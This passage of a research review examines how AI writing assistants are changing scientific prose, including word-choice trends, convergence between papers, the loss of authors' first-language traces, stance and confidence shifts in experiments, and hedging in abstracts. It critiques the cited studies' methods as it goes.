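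The last row of the table compares sentences within a single abstract, so it does not show that papers are becoming more alike. Each author may be writing more evenly while differing from other authors as much as before. Monthly averages cannot show whether this is happening, and Hubarava and Ineichen say their results "do not directly demonstrate template reuse or homogenization".

The researchers do not claim that assistants caused the changes, since machine translation and editorial fashion could have contributed. To test whether the date matters, they reran the model with earlier break points. Some of these picked up drift already under way, but November 2022 gave the largest change in trend in 19 of 20 comparisons. The changes also appear in topics unrelated to AI. Other features changed differently across fields. Hedging, for example, declined in every field except medicine.

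*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger collection of 21.36 million abstracts published between 2020 and November 2024. In 2024, vocabulary became sharply denser and more sophisticated while sentence structure became simpler, in all 26 subfields examined and in journals of every rank. In abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* going back to 1950, words had been getting longer for decades, and sentence structure had been getting simpler since about the end of the 1990s. The 2024 shift continued both trends at a faster pace.

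Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) also found changes in full papers. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, they analysed all 14,262 papers they could obtain from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. From 2021–2023 to 2024–2026, the average word grew 5% longer and the median reading-ease score fell from 29.4 to 22.3. Both changes were larger than any earlier three-year shift in the conference's history. But words began getting longer in 2021 or 2022, and the first CHI papers that could have been drafted with ChatGPT were submitted in September 2023. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI assistants accelerated a change that had already begun.

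Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found a similar change in 37,760 papers from the ACL Anthology, the archive of research on language technology. Between 2020–2022 and mid-2023 to 2024, 13% of the shared vocabulary became significantly more or less common. Some of this reflects new subject matter, such as the rise of "prompt", and the rest is stylistic, with authors replacing "use" with "utilize", "good" with "comprehensive" and "then" with "subsequently". To separate the two, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages written before ChatGPT. The vocabulary changes in those passages overlapped with the stylistic changes in the papers but hardly at all with the technical ones. Other controlled editing experiments, such as those in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), also find that assistants make drafts more formal and noun-heavy.

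The shift in the ACL papers is real but small compared with the ordinary variation in scientific writing. A model with 24 style features explained 5.6% of the variation between paragraphs from before and after ChatGPT, and 29% of the variation between original passages and their AI-improved versions.

### Words that rose and fell

Some of the best-known signs of AI drafting have already faded. In CHI papers, "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then back to 0.06 in 2026. "Intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" also rose and then fell back. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Of 17 marker words from an earlier study, 11 had more than doubled at CHI by 2024, but only six were still above double their old rate in 2026.

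Quotations from AI output do not explain the spike, because in 2024 "delve" was also common in CHI papers that never mentioned language models (0.59, compared with 0.76 in those that did). In the preprints, too, "delve" and "insight" peaked and then declined while "across" and "align" kept rising. "Delve" has also become more common in speech, so some writers may have used it without AI help.

Authors may now delete words that have become notorious, and newer models have different habits. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted "rather than" in papers on language technology. The phrase appeared 1.3 times per 10,000 words in 2019 and 9.9 times in 2026, and it was even more frequent in papers the team generated with GPT models. Two experienced reviewers, who did not know the source of each sentence, found about one in ten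 of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 ones.

The decline in the use of "delve" is poor evidence that authors have stopped using AI assistants or that their writing has become more individual, because authors in a field can replace one shared habit with another.

### How different papers are from one another

Kosch and colleagues conclude that CHI prose did not homogenize. Vocabulary became 18.9% more varied on a measure that adjusts for text length, and sentence length varied as much within papers as it had before. These results count against the idea that AI drafting produces repetitive, monotonous prose, but they only describe variety within each paper. If every author avoids repeating "use" by switching to "leverage" and "employ", each paper's vocabulary becomes more varied, but the papers also have more words in common.

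The team ran one direct test of whether papers had become more alike. For each year, they drew 25 papers at random, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of them. They repeated the draw 60 times and averaged the results. The share was 0.61% in 1982 and averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020. It was between 0.42% and 0.45% in every year from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026.

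Shared phrasing therefore rose by about a tenth, and an increase in papers about AI does not explain the rise. AI assistants are also unlikely to be the main cause, because the rise began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT and disappeared in 2026, when AI use was probably highest. However, the 2026 figure comes from a single conference, and the team treats that year's results as provisional.

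Raccuglia (2025), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Academic Writing*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua, tested whether abstracts had become more alike, using more than 60,000 from 2020 to 2024. They came from three AI conferences and from preprints in computer science, mathematics and physics. Raccuglia compared each abstract with every other from the same year and the same conference or field, for both shared words and similar meaning. After 2022, word similarity rose slightly at two of the three conferences, and similarity of meaning rose at one conference and in two of the three preprint fields. On scales where 1 means identical, most word scores were well below 0.1 and most meaning scores were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the changes over time were smaller still. Raccuglia concludes that AI assistants have not significantly homogenized abstracts in vocabulary or meaning.

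The rise was more consistent among the abstracts that used the most AI-favoured adjectives and adverbs, with 100 selected from each group and year. Word similarity increased in all six groups, and similarity of meaning increased in all but mathematics. The increase in word similarity is partly a result of the selection method, because abstracts chosen for using words from the same list will tend to share those words. But the full comparison could miss convergence within a specialism, because each field covers so many topics.

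Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, studied 69,209 papers in one specialism, health informatics (the study of medical data and computing). They used a language model trained to recognise AI-rewritten abstracts to sort the papers into those from before ChatGPT, later papers without signs of AI help, and later papers with such signs. They then mapped the papers so that those with similar content lay close together, and measured each paper's distance from the centre of its topic. Papers with signs of AI help covered fewer topics and sat closer to the centre of their topics than either of the other groups.

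Feng and colleagues suggest that assistants may help authors state more clearly where their work belongs, or may blur what sets one paper apart from another. A paper can be near the centre of its topic and still report something new. The same papers also cited more references, on a wider range of topics, so their range of sources had not narrowed along with their wording.

The study compares different papers by different people, so authors who use assistants may simply choose more central topics. It cannot show whether the concentration is growing. Together with the small and inconsistent changes at CHI and in the Padua thesis, it provides only weak evidence that the spread between papers has narrowed.

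### Traces of a first language

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, measured how much of an author's first language remains in a text by testing how often models could guess it. They trained two models on 1,600 abstracts by authors from eight language groups, counting American and British English separately, and tested them on 1,200 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, 50 for each group in each of three periods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The model built on Qwen3 was right 72.8% of the time for abstracts published up to 2015, 65.0% for 2016–2022 and 63.3% for 2023–2025. The model built on Gemma 3 was right 71.8%, 62.8% and 59.0% of the time.

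Most of the loss came before ChatGPT. The fall was statistically significant for both models after 2015 but for neither after 2022. Utami and Sasano point to neural machine translation, which Google released in 2016 and which gave researchers far more fluent English than earlier tools. But with only 400 abstracts in each period, the test would usually miss a further fall of four points, the size the Gemma model recorded, so the result does not rule out an extra effect from AI assistants.

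The table gives scores for five of the eight groups and the average for all eight. Each score combines the share of a group's abstracts that the model found with how often it was right when it named that group. A perfect score is 1.

| Group | Qwen3: to 2015 → 2016–22 → 2023–25 | Gemma 3: same periods |
|---|---|---|
| British English | 0.60 → 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Japanese | 0.76 → 0.55 → 0.46 | 0.76 → 0.62 → 0.51 |
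| Korean | 0.78 → 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.65 → 0.59 |
| French | 0.70 → 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.67 → 0.65 → 0.72 |
| Chinese | 0.88 → 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.81 → 0.74 → 0.89 |
| All eight groups | 0.73 → 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.72 → 0.61 → 0.60 |

Japanese and British authors became much harder to identify, while Chinese authors were easier to identify after 2022 than in the years just before. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers use different assistants, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, but have no direct evidence of this. The groups are approximate because the study inferred each author's first language from name and workplace.

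Lin and colleagues found something similar when they compared 2.47 million articles by authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions with 331,000 by authors with English names at American or British ones. In 2024 the Chinese group shifted further towards longer words and simpler sentences, and the team describes the two groups as diverging. Japanese and Korean authors shifted in much the same way as the Chinese, while German and French authors hardly differed from the English-speaking group. When the team had AI assistants polish abstracts from before ChatGPT, texts by Chinese and English-speaking authors all moved in the same direction, but the differences between the groups persisted.

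Assistants can therefore erase one trace of a writer's background, such as the word order that helps a classifier recognize Japanese authors, and leave another, such as the difference in average complexity between Japanese and American abstracts. When Utami and Sasano had models rewrite whole abstracts, writers' first languages became much harder to identify, and the change was larger than over the whole period since 2015. They treat this as an upper limit, since few authors have a model rewrite every sentence.

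Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, tested whether scientific writing from different countries is becoming more like that of the US. They scored how closely the titles and abstracts of 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country, resembled those of US-only papers in the same field and year. An article counted as AI-assisted if it contained a marker word whose use in its field had at least quadrupled since 2021. After ChatGPT's release, assisted articles moved closer to the US papers than unassisted articles from the same countries did, and the effect grew over time.

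The score reflects subject matter as well as style. It fell in the life sciences in 2023, and Filimonovic and colleagues suspect this was because researchers everywhere were moving on from COVID-19. American authors use AI assistants too, so some of the resemblance could come from a shared tool rather than from American habits. The team also compared the articles with US papers that had no signs of AI help, and with US papers from 2021, and describes the result as robust.

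### Does assistance help non-native authors?

Supporters of AI drafting accept that texts are becoming more alike, but they make a strong case that the gain is worth it. Journals expect standard scientific English, so people who learned English later in life spend extra time on their writing and often pay for editing. Reviewers may also mark down good research because of awkward prose. If an assistant removes that handicap, more standard writing is a sign that more people can take part.

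Several findings link AI use in papers to authors from non-English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI use in biomedical papers was about twice as high for countries where English is not the main language. The review *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) reports that articles thanking ChatGPT for language editing came mainly from non-English-speaking countries. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the move towards US writing was strongest where language barriers have mattered most, in lower-impact journals and among teams based in a single country whose language is distant from English. Feng and colleagues found that papers with signs of AI help more often had first authors based outside the English-speaking world.

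These findings show that non-native authors use assistants and that their prose changes, but not whether they benefit. Lin and colleagues found that when non-native authors' vocabulary became more complex, their output rose relative to native authors'. But an author who starts using an assistant may also be starting a more productive job, or using it for analysis as well as for English. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study of computer science by Kwon and Yang, in which publishing grew after ChatGPT but the gap in output between native and non-native speakers did not close. The 2026 paper also warns that workplace is only a rough indicator of native language, since a scholar in the United States may have learned English as an adult. A more direct test would be to send editors the same manuscripts with and without AI language help and compare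 their decisions.

AI editing may also make writing clearer, depending on the reader. Miletić and Falk asked 20 language technology researchers to compare original passages with GPT-3.5's revisions. On average, the researchers found the revisions clearer and more exciting, but they often preferred the original. Lin and colleagues found that in 2024 the vocabulary of scientific abstracts moved further from that of newspaper summaries and online discussion. Editing that helps a Korean chemist reach other chemists may make the paper harder for people outside the field to read.

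The defence also does not cover every kind of convergence. British researchers face no language barrier, yet their abstracts became harder to identify as British, and the Gemma model mostly misclassified them as American. European authors used to write "the" and "a" more often than East Asian authors, but their rate has fallen towards the East Asian one. Utami and Sasano see this as movement towards a style that assistants favour, which differs from native speakers' English. If that is right, an author who writes good English without help could come to seem unusual. Filimonovic and colleagues leave open whether the change is "genuine inclusion or a deepening dependence on a single linguistic standard".

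### Official texts

There is little research on whether official texts have become more alike. The studies of parliamentary statements, corporate and United Nations press releases and court filings estimate how much of the text had AI help, but do not compare the documents with one another. The closest evidence is Czuma's finding that em dash use rose by similar amounts in both parties in Congress, but this concerns only one punctuation mark, and the difference between the parties stayed about the same. Outside official writing, *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that the vocabulary of Wikipedia articles has become more varied over time.

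The results for research papers may not carry over to official texts. A government department often has a house style and reuses approved wording, so its statements may already be very similar, leaving little room for AI assistants to make them more so. Convergence would then be easier to see between departments or countries than within one department.

Standard wording can also distort the measurement. An early version of the CHI analysis found that shared phrasing had recently fallen, but the apparent trend came from the publisher's copyright notice, which had been left in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for 2020, compared with only 6% of papers in 2019. Press releases and ministerial statements contain far more such text, including datelines, contact details and standard descriptions of the organisation. A study that left these in could report convergence when an office had only changed its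 template.

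## How AI editing changes a draft's meaning and position

Experiments can show what an assistant does to a particular piece of writing. Researchers can randomly choose who gets an assistant, or give an assistant an existing draft and compare the result with the original. Corpus studies cannot show this because they compare texts by different people at different dates.

### An essay on money and happiness

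For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to use however they liked.

The team classified 28 of the 55 participants as light users, who said the assistant had generated less than 40% of their text. Their chat logs confirmed this. The other 27 were heavy users, who let the assistant write much or all of the essay.

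A second model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, such as a rise from 30% to about 51%. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but they reported being about as satisfied with the essays and struggling about as much with the writing. Light users gave much the same ratings as people who wrote alone.

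The experiment randomised access to the assistant but not how much people used it. Someone with no firm view on money may be more likely both to rely heavily on the assistant and to end up neutral. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure covers only the 27 heavy users.

### The same drafts revised by students and by AI

The team's other experiment used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had drafted an essay for or against self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised the draft. The team gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the AI revisions with the students' own. Because the team ran the models itself, the results did not depend on how people chose to use an assistant.

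To measure how far each essay moved, they used sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a trained model computes for a passage, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. If the numbers are coordinates, each essay is a point and revising it moves the point. Researchers usually compare two passages, with lists *u* and *v*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

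similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The team plotted the essays using only the two directions in which the essays differed most.

The students' revisions moved their essays a short way, in many different directions. All three models moved the essays further, in roughly the same direction, to an area of the map that contained no student essays.

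The essays probably shifted in a common direction because the models made the same kinds of change to every one. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students rarely changed how often they used any word class by more than 5%. The models often removed anecdotes and colloquial phrases, which had set the essays apart. The team also reports a drift towards support for self-driving cars.

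How far the essays moved depended on the instruction. Measured with one embedding model, they moved by about 0.04 to 0.05 when the request was to revise for grammar and by 0.23 to 0.35 when it was for "minimal" edits. The paper presents the second result as evidence that even light editing shifts meaning, but the "minimal" prompt told the models to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which asks for much more than light editing.

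Even the grammar figures partly reflect the expert's comments, which often asked for substantive changes. Measured with another embedding model, the shift was 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments and about three times as large with them. Asking only for grammar fixes therefore left most of the content in place.

A small shift in a draft can still include a changed claim. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked for a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and deleted "perhaps". The team says grammar edits often changed an essay's conclusion but gives no rate.

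Newer models also push texts in a common direction. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models shifted all 13 features in the same direction, whether the prompt said "improve" or only "rewrite". The rewrites had fewer first-person pronouns, longer words, more varied vocabulary and fewer causal connectives, the words that link causes to effects. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% but did not alter their direction.

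Van Nuenen concludes that rewriting mainly changed style, because the embedding similarity between originals and rewrites averaged 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret their own embeddings as evidence that meaning changed. Embeddings cannot settle whether meaning changed, because they mix content with style, and deleting a "perhaps" or reversing a comparison may barely change an essay's embedding.

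### Taking a position and sounding sure

An essay can take no side and still sound certain, so the rise in neutral essays does not show that assistants make writing less certain. "Money ends hunger and does nothing for grief" takes no side on whether money leads to happiness but states both its claims without hedging, while "I suspect money does make most people happier" takes a side and hedges it. When one participant in the essay experiment asked how money leads to happiness, the assistant replied that the relationship "is complex and multifaceted", which is also neutral and unhedged.

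Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured position and confidence separately in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another version based on the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which had AI help.

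On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. All three models shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure. The effect was smaller but still present when the model worked from the writer's own paragraph.

Perceived confidence became more uniform across writers as well as higher overall. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed least confident gained about 18 points, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. The standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

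The "more extreme" result and the rise in neutral essays probably differ because the assistants were given different information. Röttger and colleagues always gave the assistant the writer's opinion, while people writing about happiness could ask for an essay without offering a view. An assistant may write a balanced overview when it is given no position, and argue more strongly when it is given one. Neither study tested this.

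Few writers in the political study corrected the shift. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, although most said they did not want to seem more extreme. In follow-up studies, warning writers about the shift did not change their choices, and instructing the model to preserve their stance did not reduce the shift.

### Writing alongside an assistant

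Early experiments on co-writing, in which a person writes and a model offers suggestions, tested whether different people's texts become more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 freelance writers produce 300 essays, a third of them alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it was used for. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 showed no statistically significant increase in similarity. The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone.

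In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking for leave. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

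That measure cannot show which group's writing had changed, so the team compared Indian essays written with AI to American essays written without it, and then did the reverse. In both comparisons, the essays were more alike than when neither group used AI, but the increase was nearly twice as large when the Indian writers used it. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Indian accounts of Diwali written without AI often described worship rituals, while those written with it tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

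The assistant affected style as well as subject matter. A classifier correctly identified the author's country for 82.9% of leave emails written alone and 60% of those written with suggestions, even though the emails mentioned no dishes or festivals. Grammar correction does not explain the change, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. The experiment was small, and its similarity tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent when they came from only 118 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

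More recent experiments show that the effect depends on what the assistant contributes and how much people revise. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a camera. Half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. The assistant's first drafts were far more alike than the versions people submitted, so people's revisions recovered much of the variety, but AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 tests. Paying people for originality made the assisted camera pitches more varied. The effect on the short stories was mostly in the same direction, but not significant.

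In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), people invented metaphors with and without an AI assistant. When the assistant supplied the ideas, the metaphors became more alike. When people supplied the ideas and the assistant helped only with the explanations, the metaphors stayed as varied as those written without AI, but the explanations became more similar in style. The second arrangement is closer to how many officials and researchers work, since they start from a policy or a result and ask for help with the wording.

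Reading an AI answer can be enough to influence what someone writes. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) found that people who had seen a complete AI answer about a short story wrote answers closer to it in wording and sentiment. The study had only 47 participants.

Most of these people were paid for short tasks with little at stake. Jo and Raghavan's results suggest that people converge less when they have a reason to stand out. A press officer or civil servant may instead have a reason to write something standard and safe.

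### Why assistants share a style

Assistants from different companies often give the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found very similar responses, some with long stretches of identical wording. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to pick one of many equally good answers. When they had to name a condiment, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

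Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which can continue any passage. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by preference tuning on pairs of answers in which one ranks higher. A final stage often rewards answers that a program can check. GPT-3 was a base model and InstructGPT had gone through post-training, so the 2023 essays were early evidence that post-training narrows what models write.

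Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this narrowing in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

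| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reward stage | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reward stage only | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think version was trained on examples written by only two other models, which Karouzos and colleagues think explains its steep early loss of diversity. It is hard to compare the Think and Instruct versions cleanly because Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model. Part of the narrowing is useful, since post-training removes wrong answers. Vocabulary stayed varied or became more varied while meanings converged.

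Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly reveals preferences that the base model already has. They fine-tuned a base model on general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the topics they would test. Asked for metaphors about time, the model favoured one image, usually a river. When they added one example that called time a sandwich, the model never used that image, and 48% of its metaphors for time were still rivers. Adding one example of an image the model already favoured made that image much more common. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the example was repeated five to seven times, so fine-tuning can introduce a new habit if the data repeat it enough.

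The two accounts are compatible. Pretraining may determine which answer a model favours, and post-training may determine how rarely it gives any other. Companies that pretrain on similar text would then produce models that favour similar answers. Training a model on other models' answers, as Olmo 3's developers did, could also pass on those models' habits.

Training on human ratings may add to the effect. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training a model to please many raters favours prose that appeals to most people over prose that suits one writer. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that writers accepted a system's text less often after it was trained to reduce the unwanted shifts in opinion.

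Post-training flattens some features more than others. In fiction, *Narrative Flattening* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models wrote with less emotional charge than their base models in all nine comparisons, but the narrowing of style varied between model families. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that models tend to shift texts in similar directions, yet some reproduced the original style very closely with the right prompt and settings. The shared style is therefore a strong default that developers and users can partly override.

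## Whether researchers hedge less since ChatGPT

AI assistants change the drafts people give them, but experiments cannot show whether published research now expresses less doubt. Three large studies have counted hedges in paper abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release, each using its own list of words.

### Machine-learning abstracts

In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from 2020 to 2025 from four leading machine-learning conferences, 16,754 submitted before ChatGPT's release and 28,192 after it. They then counted two sets of words in the abstracts.

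| Set | Words | Before, per 1,000 words | After, per 1,000 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | may, might, could, possibly, potentially, suggest, indicate, appear, seem, likely | 1.88 | 1.45 | −23% |
| Assertive words | demonstrate, achieve, outperform, prove, show, establish, confirm | 9.29 | 9.25 | −0.4% |

The 23% fall is small in absolute terms because hedges were already rare. The average 200-word abstract went from 0.38 hedges to 0.29, or about one fewer hedge in every twelve abstracts. Even before ChatGPT, roughly two-thirds or more of these abstracts must have contained none of the ten words.

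The sample is so large that the fall in hedging is very unlikely to be chance, but hedging levels in the two periods overlap heavily. The study's test statistic implies that a random abstract from the earlier period would hedge more than a random one from the later period about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

The mix of conferences also differs between the periods. Two of the four, ICML and EMNLP, appear only after ChatGPT's release. The other two appear in both periods, and hedging fell by 31% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR. The number of ICLR papers drops from 3,783 in 2023 to 2,258 in 2024, although the field was growing, so the earlier years may include rejected submissions that the later ones leave out. The number of NeurIPS papers rises steadily, so its larger fall in hedging does not have this problem.

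### Civil engineering abstracts

In *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, Morgan Sanger and Brett Maurer studied 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025. The twelve hedges they counted were "would", "perhaps", "tend to" and everything on the SciZoom list except "indicate". Hedges per sentence dropped clearly starting in about 2024.

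To see where the drop came from, Sanger and Maurer separated out 1,701 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 that an AI assistant had probably influenced. Each contained at least two common marker words, such as "enhance" or "offer", and at least two rarer ones. Most of the drop was in this group. The decline was smaller in the remaining abstracts, and they suggest it may come from AI-assisted abstracts that their strict rule missed.

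Counting hedges per sentence slightly exaggerates the difference. Sentences in the flagged abstracts averaged about 24 words, one fewer than in the rest, so the same rate of hedges per word would give about 4% fewer hedges per sentence.

Selection is a bigger problem, because authors who write "enhance" and "demonstrate" may hedge less with or without an assistant. The same rule flags 895 abstracts from 2000 to 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT existed, which could be used to test this. If those also hedge less than other abstracts of their time, the marker words go with confident prose even without ChatGPT. But Sanger and Maurer left them out of the comparison. The flagged group also over-represents some subjects. In 2025 the rule flagged 34.6% of abstracts in construction journals and 12.9% in geotechnical ones, so any difference in hedging between those subjects would affect the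 result.

### Preprints in four fields

Hubarava and Ineichen applied their interrupted time series to fixed lists of hedges and words expressing certainty. Their main figures are changes in slope, not level. If hedging rose by 0.10 per 1,000 words a year before ChatGPT and by 0.04 a year afterwards, the change in slope would be −0.06 even though hedging was still rising. Hubarava and Ineichen write that hedging declined in AI, statistics and quantitative biology and increased in medicine, but the slope figures show only that the slope decreased in the first three fields and increased in medicine.

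They also estimated a difference in level by extending each field's earlier trend through 2023 and 2024 and measuring how far the actual figures were from it. The table gives both results in standard deviations of the monthly average before ChatGPT. An asterisk marks figures that are not statistically significant.

| Abstracts | Hedges: yearly change in trend | Hedges: gap from old trend, 2023–24 | Certainty terms: yearly change in trend | Certainty terms: gap from old trend, 2023–24 |
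|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.31 | +0.09* | +1.10* | +3.43 |
| Quantitative biology | −0.56 | −0.94 | +0.65* | +2.46 |
| Statistics | −0.98 | −0.89 | +0.70 | +1.50 |
| Medicine | +0.81 | +0.91 | +1.39 | +1.98 |

The AI row is odd. The average month in 2023–24 was a little over a year after ChatGPT's release, so if the trend had only changed slope at the release, the gap should be slightly larger than one year's change in trend. This is roughly true in the other three fields, but in AI the gap is close to zero instead of about −1.5. Either hedging in AI abstracts jumped at first and then fell, or it followed its earlier trend for about two years and then dropped. Neither fits the simple explanation that assistants started deleting hedges as soon as AI researchers adopted them.

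This also affects the machine-learning result, because Jang and colleagues compared the averages of two periods and so cannot tell a new fall in hedging from one already under way. If AI preprints were still on their old trend in 2024, some of the SciZoom fall may be a continuation of the older decline. This is only a possibility, since the two studies used different papers and word lists. Yearly counts from the SciZoom papers would help to settle it.

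Certainty terms were above their earlier trend in all four fields, while the frequency of SciZoom's assertive words stayed flat. Differences between the word lists probably explain some of that gap.

### Full papers and bolder claims

None of the three studies counted hedges in the body of papers, where authors have more room to express doubt. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an open-weight OpenAI model to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each part of a paper stated the main result, across 14,149 articles from eight journals. In six journals, the discussion section stated the result least strongly. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections were about equally strong.

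An author could therefore cut "may" from an abstract but keep it in the discussion. Counting hedges in discussion sections would be especially useful, because that is also where Holzwarth and colleagues found the most signs of AI help in biomedicine.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of full papers, examined about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health and life sciences. It tested 14,484 common words for a change of trend in 2022 and found that 796 surged, 199 declined and 71 rose and then fell. The study did not count hedges as a group, but none of the ten strongest surges or five strongest declines was a hedge. Most other features, such as variety of vocabulary and number of tables, continued their earlier trends.

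Their results also suggest that changes in abstracts extend to the rest of the paper. In computer science, mathematics and physics papers, the words that surged most rose from 0.24% of abstract text in 2015 to 0.55% in 2025, and from 0.11% to 0.25% of body text. Both shares grew about 2.3-fold. If assistants remove hedges as they add these words, hedges should also have become rarer in the body, but this has not yet been counted.

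Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, measured boldness without a word list. They sampled 8,485 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and proceeded in four steps:

1. A model extracted the methods and results from each paper, leaving out the authors' framing.
2. A model wrote 30 new abstracts from that material in 30 styles, ranging from very cautious to very bold.
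3. GPT-4o compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and picked the one that made stronger claims.
4. A Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players, turned the wins and losses into a score.

In that model, an abstract of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). The score is the logarithm of the strength, so an abstract one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. Because all the abstracts in a comparison describe the same results, a high score reflects bold writing rather than strong findings. Human raters with computer science degrees agreed with GPT-4o in 88% of a sample of comparisons.

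Average scores drifted down slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023, which makes the rise harder to explain as the continuation of an old trend. Qiu and colleagues also divided 2,000 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by score. They estimated that AI had modified 9.0% of the text in the most cautious group and 20.9% in the boldest. However, claims of novelty and broad impact also raise the score, so it could rise even if researchers hedged as much as before.

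*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* summarises a study of 17 million papers by Cunningham and colleagues, which also found that writing in computer science and engineering has moved towards "hyperbole" since 2023.

### What a word list misses

The clearest weakness of a lexicon count is that many hedge words have other meanings. "Users may choose a setting" gives permission, and "recommender systems suggest films" describes a product. If the software ignores capital letters, "patients admitted in May" also counts as a hedge. Assertive words have the same problem. "We prove that the algorithm converges" usually reports a theorem, and "achieve" and "outperform" mostly report benchmark scores, so SciZoom's second list is a poor measure of how sure authors sound.

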